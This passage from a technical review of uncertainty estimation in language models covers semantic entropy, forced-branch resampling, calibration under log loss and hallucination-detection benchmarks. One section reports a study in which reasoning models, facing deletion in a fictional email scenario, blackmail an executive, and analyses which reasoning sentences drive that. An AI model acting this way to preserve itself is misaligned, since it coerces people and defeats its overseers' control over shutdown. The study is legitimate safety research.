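This procedure produces rare meanings far more often than ordinary sampling would, so counting its answers equally would overstate the model's uncertainty. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the model and q its probability under the forced procedure. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, this ratio is the probability the model gave the forced token. Suppose a model writes "KRAS G12C" but gave "D" a probability of 0.05 at the last step. Forcing "D" produces a second answer, "KRAS G12D". If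 both answers count equally, the semantic entropy is 0.69, as if they were equally likely. With weights of 1 and 0.05, rescaled to add up to one, the entropy is 0.19, close to the true value of 0.20.

Aichberger and colleagues tested the method on four models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters from OPT, an older open model family. In both conditions, they used ten answers per question and the same formula for semantic entropy. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

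| Question set | Ordinary sampling | Forced alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (answers of a sentence) | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CoQA (questions about a given passage) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On CoQA, ten forced answers contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples but did not predict errors any better. The extra meanings probably had such low probabilities that they barely affected the entropy. The gain on TruthfulQA is substantial, but scores on that set were also sensitive to other choices, such as the entropy formula. For the smallest model, replacing the 2023 formula for semantic entropy with the corrected one raised AUROC from 0.41 to 0.85, and forcing then raised it to 0.92.

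The method needed at least 15% to 33% less computation than ordinary sampling, depending on the question set, because it reuses the beginning of the initial answer.

### Resampling at every token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went further and branched at every position. They were looking for forking tokens, which are single tokens that send the rest of the text towards a different outcome.

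They had GPT-3.5 write one answer, always taking the most probable token. At each position t, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, fixed each of them in turn and drew 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of final answers at position t is then

o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t, w),

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after w. A statistical model then searched for positions at which o(t) changed abruptly.

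In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and after that nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The model's confidence rose from about 40% at the start of this answer to about 100% at the end.

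The researchers analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At least one abrupt change appeared in 63% of answers on the task of joining the last letters of four names, and in 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The figure was 27–32% for two sets of maths problems and a set of multi-step factual questions, 7% for short stories, and 0% for keeping track of a coin. Some forking tokens looked trivial. In one maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was "by" or an opening parenthesis.

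These results make it harder to use Δ as a measure of knowledge. By the end of a response, the earlier text has nearly determined the answer, so the gap between the top two tokens will be large even if the reasoning contains an invented fact. A high Δ mainly shows that the answer fits what the model has just written.

In the case of the two actresses, ordinary sampling from the beginning would also have revealed the uncertainty, since the model started at only 40%. The forced branches also show where in the answer the uncertainty lies, and so which claim needs checking. But they take a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens to analyse a single answer.

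### Removing a step of reasoning

Sentences are more practical units than single tokens for models that write thousands of tokens before answering. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to measure how much a sentence matters. It used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, and ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

One way to measure how much each sentence matters is to interrupt the model after it, add "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model answers over 100 trials. Calculations matter most by this measure. Another way is to go back to just before the sentence, let the model write everything from there 100 times, and compare the answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow one with a different meaning. When measured this way, plans and expressions of doubt (such as "Wait…")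 matter most.

The rankings differ because a model forced to answer early cannot use steps it would reliably have written later. Scattered answers after the reasoning is cut short may therefore come from unfinished work rather than ignorance.

Full resampling has its own difficulty: after losing a sentence, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly:

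1. Delete the sentence and resample from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, delete the new one as well and resample from there.
4. Count the rounds until the idea stays away. This count is the sentence's resilience.
5. Compare the outcomes of texts in which the idea never came back with the outcomes when the original sentence was present.

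They applied this to four open reasoning models in a fictional scenario. The model manages email at a company that is about to wipe the model, and it learns from the inbox that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. The model still resorted to blackmail without them. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, so the blackmail did not depend on the stated motive. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

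The researchers also tested whether the source of the replacement text matters. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by a person, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in another context barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that exact point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as before after 24.5% of human-written insertions, compared with 11.4% of its own sentences. The overall pattern was similar when they chose the insertion points at random.

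If a model returns to its original answer after being forced to continue from text it was unlikely to generate, it may simply have ignored that text.

### Branching only where the model is uncertain

At most positions in a text, the model has no real choice of next token, so newer methods branch only where the entropy of the next token is high. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the number of branches should rise with this entropy, because it converts into a rough number of plausible next tokens, just as semantic entropy converts into an equivalent number of meanings.

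*Cautious Next Token Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea within a single response. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the program samples several continuations up to the next punctuation mark and keeps the one with the highest average token probability. It samples more continuations when the entropy is higher. On 200 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 41.5% to 47.1% but used three times as many tokens. The method gives no measure of spread, because the program discards the other continuations.

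*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the alternatives. It branches at a token if the token's entropy is in the top fifth and the model's attention pattern suggests that the token is important. It stops branching at 20 responses and computes the entropy of their final answers. Across three Qwen2.5 models and four question sets, this score had a higher AUROC than the same entropy computed from 20 ordinary samples in eight of twelve comparisons, a lower one in three and an equal one in one. The average gain was less than 0.01. Branching did more to help the models find a right answer at least once. In a test on MATH problems with the smallest model, branching at random positions did significantly worse, which suggests that entropy identifies useful places to branch.

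*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to that conclusion. The method writes one response, finds the token at which the model was least confident, draws 32 continuations from there and takes a vote. With Qwen3-8B on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, it was right 81.8% of the time, against 80.1% for 32 complete samples, and used 30% fewer tokens. When the researchers forked a DeepSeek model at its *most* confident token instead, its accuracy on the same problems stayed at 86.0%. Much of the saving may come from sharing the beginning of the response, wherever the fork is.

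All 32 continuations share the same beginning and any mistakes in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 32 complete samples.

High entropy can also reflect only a choice of layout. *TreeAdv* (2026) lists tokens, including spaces and brackets, at which its program never branches because the alternatives rarely differ in meaning. Skipping these tokens saves computation, but it could miss a fork like the parenthesis that changed the answer in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

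### What a forced branch proves

If a model is forced to start differently and still returns to the same answer, that answer doesn't depend on a single unlucky token. This evidence is stronger if the model could have written the forced text itself. The answer may still be wrong, because the model could return to a learned misconception just as reliably.

A model that follows the forced start is harder to interpret. It may lack the knowledge that would bring it back to its original answer, or it may only be keeping the text coherent. Writers usually support what they have just written, and a model trained to predict their text learns to do the same. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a storyteller who says "Billy woke up in a hole" but means "hotel". The storyteller probably wouldn't change the story to fit the slip, but a language model might.

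There is good evidence that models do this even with falsehoods they can recognise. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions for which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation. When shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The same thing may have happened after GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia Sara", since its next step falsely placed her in the film the question was about.

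Macar and colleagues found a similar effect in longer reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and chose chains of reasoning that reached B without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often it answered B. The model was following an argument it had been less likely to take on its own.

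The most direct control is to ask the model about the claim again in a fresh conversation, without the forced text. If the model rejects a claim it had defended, it more likely defended the claim to stay consistent with the forced text than because it didn't know the claim was false. The test must include true claims as well as false ones, because otherwise a model that rejected every claim would seem to recognise all its mistakes.

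A second control uses questions that the model answers reliably. Suppose the model follows a wrong start on 75% of the questions it can't answer. If it also does so on 70% of the questions it can answer, whether it follows the start is almost no evidence of whether it knows the answer, but it would be strong evidence if the second figure were 10%. Correct starts are also useful, because a model that follows them but abandons wrong ones is doing more than keeping its text coherent.

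It also helps to force a change that should make no difference, such as a synonym, or to branch at a random position. This shows how much the answer moves after any interruption. (Putting a rival answer in the prompt, which can help to separate ambiguity from ignorance, and rewording the question are related tests that leave the model free to choose its own beginning.)

Finally, the model should be free to keep writing after the forced text before it answers. If it has to answer immediately, it can't write "Wait" and correct itself. The model should finish its response many times, so that any knowledge it has can affect the answers.

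## Why would a model agree with itself when it knows the answer?

Repeated sampling and forced continuations both measure a model's output probabilities, which can be high for a false answer. Agreement is evidence of truth only if something links those probabilities to the facts. The best candidate for that link is how a base model learns to predict text.

### What log loss rewards

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token of its training text in turn. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

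Suppose that 90% of the texts that name sotorasib's target identify it as G12C and 10% as G12D. A model that gives G12C a probability of p then has an average loss of −(0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p)). The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when p is 0.9. It rises to 0.55 if p is too low, at 0.6, and to 0.47 if p is too high, at 0.99.

If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text and every date is equally likely, the model gets the lowest expected loss, 5.90, by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability. Putting half the probability on one date raises the expected loss to 6.57. The model can't learn this from the missing birthday, but it can learn it from the many other people's birthdays in the training text, each of which was new to it once. Confident guesses raised its average loss on those too, so it learned to spread probability across the dates when it doesn't know the answer.

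### From tokens to meanings

Log loss applies to tokens, while the sampling methods compare the meanings of answers. Good token probabilities don't guarantee good probabilities for whole answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

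Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of when calibration carries over to meanings. They sort all possible responses to a question x into classes by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of the most likely class:

c(x) = maxₖ Σ p(z | x), summed over all responses z in class k.

This is the vote share that infinitely many samples would give. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its top answer is right. The argument that pretraining produces this has three steps:

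1. Miscalibration leaves an improvement on the table. Suppose a model's top answer has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 0.64, and rescaling, brings the confidence down to 0.6 and cuts the loss by about 0.02 per question.
2. Pretraining finds improvements of this kind if they are easy to learn.
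3. The improvement is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer before writing it. It has to adjust the first token already, so it needs some estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris", however it goes on to phrase that.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the first step by showing that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. The second step is an assumption, but it is plausible because developers watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises. (Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.) A proof for the third step shows that the adjustment needs only a small addition to the model, provided the model can already estimate which answer it is likely to give, even if it does not know which answer is correct.

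The theory therefore applies when a model is trained with log loss, the question resembles its training text, and the model can predict its likely answer in advance. Reward-based training doesn't meet the log loss condition. Reasoning before answering tends to make the answer hard to predict in advance, because a model that could predict the result of a long calculation would have little need to do it.

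Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

| Setting | What the theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering directly | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size |
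| Post-trained model | No guarantee | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base model, reasoning first (maths only) | No guarantee | Underconfident |

They also tested the third step by training a small add-on for each of five base models to give the final answer immediately, with the same probabilities as the full model. Where the add-on did this badly, the model also tended to be poorly calibrated. Most of these cases involved reasoning.

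On grade-school word problems, the underconfident models' most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but it often won by a small margin. Someone who took its share of the votes as its chance of being right would have rejected many correct answers.

Training with log loss rewards a model for separating what it knows from what it doesn't, as far as it can. Calibration alone wouldn't make the model agree with itself when it knows the answer, since a calibrated model can be equally confident on every question. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question, but could be certain, and right, on half of them, and is right 40% of the time on the rest. Changing its confidence to 1 on the first half and 0.4 on the second would reduce its average log loss from 0.61 to 0.34, counting only whether the top answer is right.

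### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala estimated how often a calibrated base model should have to guess, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many facts it missed. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Darwin's three times, and those of two other people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so Turing's estimate is that the next mention has about a 20% chance of being of someone new.

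Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the model's error rate, N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. The term m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), or the smallest such number if it varies by question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers with the probability those answers have in the training distribution.

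A calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the lower bound is 19% with a billion training examples. With a million, it is only 8% because the third term is still large.

The proof relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers the model never saw, so we can imagine drawing the missing birthdays at random after training. The model would then do no better than chance at classifying a date as true or false for one of these people, which means an error rate of one half. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. Twice one half is one, so the model gets nearly all of the missing birthdays wrong unless it gives up some calibration.

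In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data, including those seen once, and spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers to the other questions. The sampling methods are ideally suited to this model. Ten samples would all agree on Einstein's birthday, but for someone whose birthday isn't in the training data, they would give ten different dates 88% of the time. A model that invented one date for that person and repeated it would have a large δ.

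Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 facts about films and controlling how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a final share this far below 100% because miscalibration rose too.

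Researchers then made models miscalibrated on purpose. In a small language model fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced false statements by about 40%. In two other models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The method seems to work by making the model overconfident about some facts, so that it less often states those it is unsure of. A model can therefore become more accurate while its probabilities become a worse guide to its accuracy.

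The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern could supply. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, or on country capitals, which appear repeatedly in the training text. Kalai and Vempala note that it doesn't explain invented references to articles either, since most articles are mentioned in several places; a model may lack the capacity to store them all. The theorem also depends on assumptions about how evenly truth is distributed among unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, although a further assumption removes the problem.

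### When the text is wrong

Log loss also rewards a model for learning misconceptions. If 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a popular falsehood, the model minimises its loss, and is perfectly calibrated to what people write, when it gives the falsehood a probability of 0.8.

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, so their theorem doesn't cover this case. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude it too. They expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions don't resemble the training text in the way their theory requires.

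Such errors can also go unnoticed when a model is well calibrated on average. A model that is right on 90% of the questions where its confidence is 0.9 is calibrated at that level, even if its answers to the other 10% are all popular misconceptions. For someone who asks mainly about topics on which people are often mistaken, high agreement will be much less reliable than it is on average.

### What post-training optimises

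Log loss heavily penalises a model for being certain and wrong, but a reward for right answers doesn't. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, and the one it favours is right 60% of the time. Under log loss, the best probability for the favoured answer is 0.6. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it averages 0.52 points per question by sampling at 60/40 and 0.60 by always giving the favoured answer. The reward therefore pushes the probability towards 1. All samples then agree on every question, even though 40% of the answers are wrong and the model has learned no new facts.

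Not all post-training works like this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses with the same log loss as before. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, either with a second model that predicts human preferences or by checking the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to predict human preferences often favour confident responses, whether right or wrong.

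OpenAI's plots of GPT-4, which showed calibration worsening after reinforcement learning, date from 2023 and are now history. Recent measurements come from open models, for which researchers can get both the base and the post-trained version. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six such pairs on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence. These are the larger models in each family:

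| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Calibration error, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

Across all six pairs, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase came from the training itself, and less than a fifth came from the chat format in which people normally use these models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) that post-trained models often give their chosen answer a probability close to 1, so these probabilities differ little from one question to another. Huang, Li and colleagues report a sharp rise in confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026).

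Comparisons between training methods support the explanation from log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made its calibration worse.

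Rewarding only verified correct answers has a milder effect, at least in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). On the training question set, it raised accuracy by 32% relative to the starting models and reduced calibration error by 5%. On three other sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error grew by 9%. The models' added confidence carried over to new questions better than their added accuracy did.

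### Less varied answers

Post-training also makes responses less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3, all built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from maths to story writing, and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

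| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most, and reinforcement learning alone did little. This can still fit the results on calibration, because log loss matches a model to whatever text it trains on. The examples for the Think version came from just two other models, and a model that reproduces the frequencies in narrow text will have little variety in its own answers. Its probabilities may then reflect how often those two models gave an answer, which is not a direct measure of how often the answer is true. The pattern also varies between models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the diversity of OLMo-2-7B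 fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning.

Turning off the Think version's reasoning made its answers less accurate but didn't bring the variety back, so the narrowing was already in the model's weights.

Some of this narrowing is an improvement. On grade-school word problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and the Think version on 93%, yet both solved nearly all the problems at least once in 16 tries. Training had mostly moved probability onto right answers that the base model could already produce. To separate this improvement from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct responses only. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, which means most of the variety lost on that test had been among acceptable responses.

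After post-training, a model's answers can agree because it recalls facts better, because it was trained on a narrow set of examples, or because it was rewarded for committing to a best guess. The share of answers that agree doesn't distinguish between these causes, but other signals may still be useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, a 2026 comparison of training methods on maths problems, models trained with reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence estimates for combining several answers. Using confidence from selected parts of their reasoning beat a plain majority vote by 6.1 points.

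Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that models lose it because developers generally don't measure it. The researchers who tested rewards for correct answers also tried a method that rewards calibration measured over the meanings of answers. It reduced calibration error by 64% on the training set's questions and by 31% on the others, and kept about 70% of the gain in accuracy.

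A model that declines to guess is a special case. Kalai and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that aligned models should not hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean calibration to the training text, in which people seldom say that they don't know. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess departs from that text, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still be justified.

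## How well does disagreement predict wrong answers?

Post-training can make a model's answers agree whether or not they are right, so only tests against an answer key can show how well agreement predicts correctness. The best-known test is in the 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy. Its models are now old, and some of its comparisons have had different results in later tests, but researchers still compare their results with it.

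### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They asked each model 400 questions from each set, which gave 30 combinations of task and model. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few errors with them. They marked one low-temperature answer to each question as right or wrong, and measured how well four scores predicted whether that answer was right.

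| Score | What it needs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples and their token probabilities | 0.790 |
| Plain entropy, which ignores meaning | Ten samples and their token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Ten samples and up to 20 worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal activity and a set of marked answers | 0.687 |

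Even with an AUROC of 0.790, if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right answer will have the higher semantic entropy about one time in five. Average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

Some of the method's mistakes came from the grouping step. LLaMA 2 was asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

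To test longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other biographical coverage online. They extracted 150 claims and checked each by hand. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. When the researchers discarded the claims each method rated most suspect, discrete semantic entropy also left the most accurate set, until about 20% of the claims were gone. Beyond that point, one of the ways of asking did slightly better. The test was small, and claims from the same biography are not independent.

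### Were most of the errors confabulations?

The answer key counted every kind of error, including misconceptions and faulty reasoning. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, but a trained classifier can in principle learn to recognise one. Semantic entropy still predicted errors better than the classifier, so Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a main type of error in the models of the time.

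A rough calculation suggests that most errors come with scattered answers when semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.790. Let s be the share of errors that do. Suppose semantic entropy ranks all of these above every right answer, and does no better than chance on the errors that the model repeats. Its AUROC then can't exceed s + 0.5(1 − s). For the AUROC to reach 0.790, s must be at least 0.58, and higher if semantic entropy misses some of the scattered errors. However, scatter doesn't prove ignorance, because a faulty method can also give varying results, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in a word.

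The comparison with the classifier is weaker evidence, since a poor classifier would also explain the result. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and found the reverse ranking. On question answering, a trained probe called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the model, while semantic entropy had 0.59 to 0.66. Training on questions from the same datasets gave the probe an advantage, but the 2024 classifier had the same advantage and still lost to semantic entropy.

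A more direct test is to withhold inconsistent answers and measure how many errors this removes. In the SimpleQA experiment on GPT-5, it removed about two thirds of them. So most errors were still scattered for a much stronger model, at least on short questions about obscure facts. The share of scattered errors is probably lower on questions that invite popular misconceptions.

### Where the methods stand now

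Li and colleagues tested all the methods on the same responses from four open models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The methods that compare samples all used the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1. The table gives AUROCs for six of the methods, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Question answering | Maths | Summaries |
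|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | Internal activity and marked answers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | The probability the model gives to "false" when asked about its answer | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Five samples | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own words | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
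| Semantic entropy | Five samples and their probabilities | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy is last or tied for last in every column. But SelfCheckGPT did much better with the same samples, so they must contain information that this version of semantic entropy did not capture.

The grouping step is a likely cause. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) grouped whole responses to "What is the capital of Australia?" Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. The longer responses didn't follow from the shorter ones, so the program put them in separate groups, and the entropy was close to its maximum even though the model nearly always gave the same answer. When they compared only the final answers on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, their AUROC was 0.87. Readers of a semantic entropy figure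 therefore need to know whether the program grouped whole responses or only final answers.

Other recent figures are also higher than those of Li and colleagues. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) followed the 2024 procedure with a newer model, Mistral Small 24B. With five samples, discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 on four of the original question sets.

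Self-evaluation, which asks the model about its own answer, has become more competitive, as Farquhar and colleagues thought it might. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, it scored worse than chance with Llama 2 (0.44 to 0.47) but reached 0.65 to 0.84 with Mistral Small. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a small study of very small models, also found that self-evaluation beat self-consistency, by 0.69 to 0.64.

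The results of Li and colleagues also differ between model families. On question answering, a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures similarity had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73 with the Llama models but 0.60 and 0.62 with the Qwen3 models. Self-evaluation did better with the Qwen3 models (0.74 and 0.77) than with the Llama models (0.68 and 0.72). Post-training that makes answers agree would produce this pattern, but the two families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that it was the cause.

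No method did well on summaries. A summary can be wrong because one detail departs from its source, and a single score for the whole response easily misses that. The probes did best when the model had to call software tools, where SAPLMA averaged 0.89.

### Are the leading models still inconsistent?

Most of these benchmarks use small open models, partly because probes need access to a model's internal activity. Evidence on the strongest models is better for how often they are inconsistent than for how well inconsistency predicts their errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

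If a model failed on the same questions every time, whatever form they took, the two figures would be about equal. The gap shows that many errors occur only on some tries, and any method based on disagreement depends on such errors. Even a small error rate can produce a gap this large, since a model with a 3% chance of error on each try gets all five of five independent tries right 86% of the time. But some of the inconsistency may appear only when the wording changes, and resampling one prompt wouldn't reveal it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is also weaker evidence about factual knowledge than about reading images.

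### Languages with little training text

Models make many more errors in languages that are rare in their training text. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, measured whether error detection also deteriorates, using four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions such as "What is the capital of Irion County?", average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier that detected errors from the models' internal activity fell much less, from 0.79 in English to about 0.74 in Bengali and 0.70 in Urdu.

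Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT predicted errors less well than the classifier in every language. Semantic entropy's AUROC was also fairly stable across languages. In Bengali and Urdu, accuracy on the same questions changed four to five times as much. Accuracy and AUROC changed by more similar amounts on multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy was 31% lower in Bengali than in English and the classifier's AUROC was 18% lower.

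The classifier was trained on marked answers in each language. A similar one trained only on English scored about 0.80 in English but 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to chance. Sampling methods don't need marked answers, which is an advantage where nobody has collected any.

Agreement can be weaker evidence that an answer is right in one language than in another, even when the AUROC is the same. Suppose a cut-off keeps 70% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones in both languages. In a language where the model is right 77% of the time, 89% of the kept answers are right, but in one where it is right 28% of the time, only 48% are.

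### Passing hard questions to a stronger model

Disagreement can also help a developer decide which questions a cheap model should pass to an expensive one. Pishehvar and colleagues tried this on 250 GSM8K problems with two Gemma 3 models, one 12 times the size of the other. The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large one on 48.4%. When the small model passed the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large one, overall accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when it passed the same number at random. The combination beat the large model because it kept some of the small model's right answers to problems that the large one got wrong.

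Entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but it was worse at predicting whether the large model would correct them (0.73). The small model's samples contain no direct information about which questions the large model can answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, both models were wrong on 72% of questions in a pilot. The small model's uncertainty might be justified there, but passing the question to the large model would rarely help, and a search engine would probably help more.

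The savings can also disappear. Count one answer from the small model as 1 unit of cost and one from the large model as 12, in line with their sizes. Ten samples per question plus the large model's answers to 56% of them cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units, while asking the large model every time costs 12. In general, if k is the number of samples, r the share of questions passed on and γ the cost of a large-model answer, this arrangement saves money only if

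γ > k/(1 − r).

Here γ would have to be about 23. Cutting the number of samples to five reduced the cost to 11.6 units, with 55% of questions passed on and 52.0% accuracy. In that comparison, the AUROC was 0.862 with ten samples, 0.865 with five and 0.791 with three.

### How evaluations mislead

A high AUROC may only show that a score tracks how hard the questions look. Pishehvar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, on invented arithmetic problems, where it had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. They then tried a rule that multiplies the number of digits by the number of operations. It predicted wrong answers about as well without using a language model, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83.

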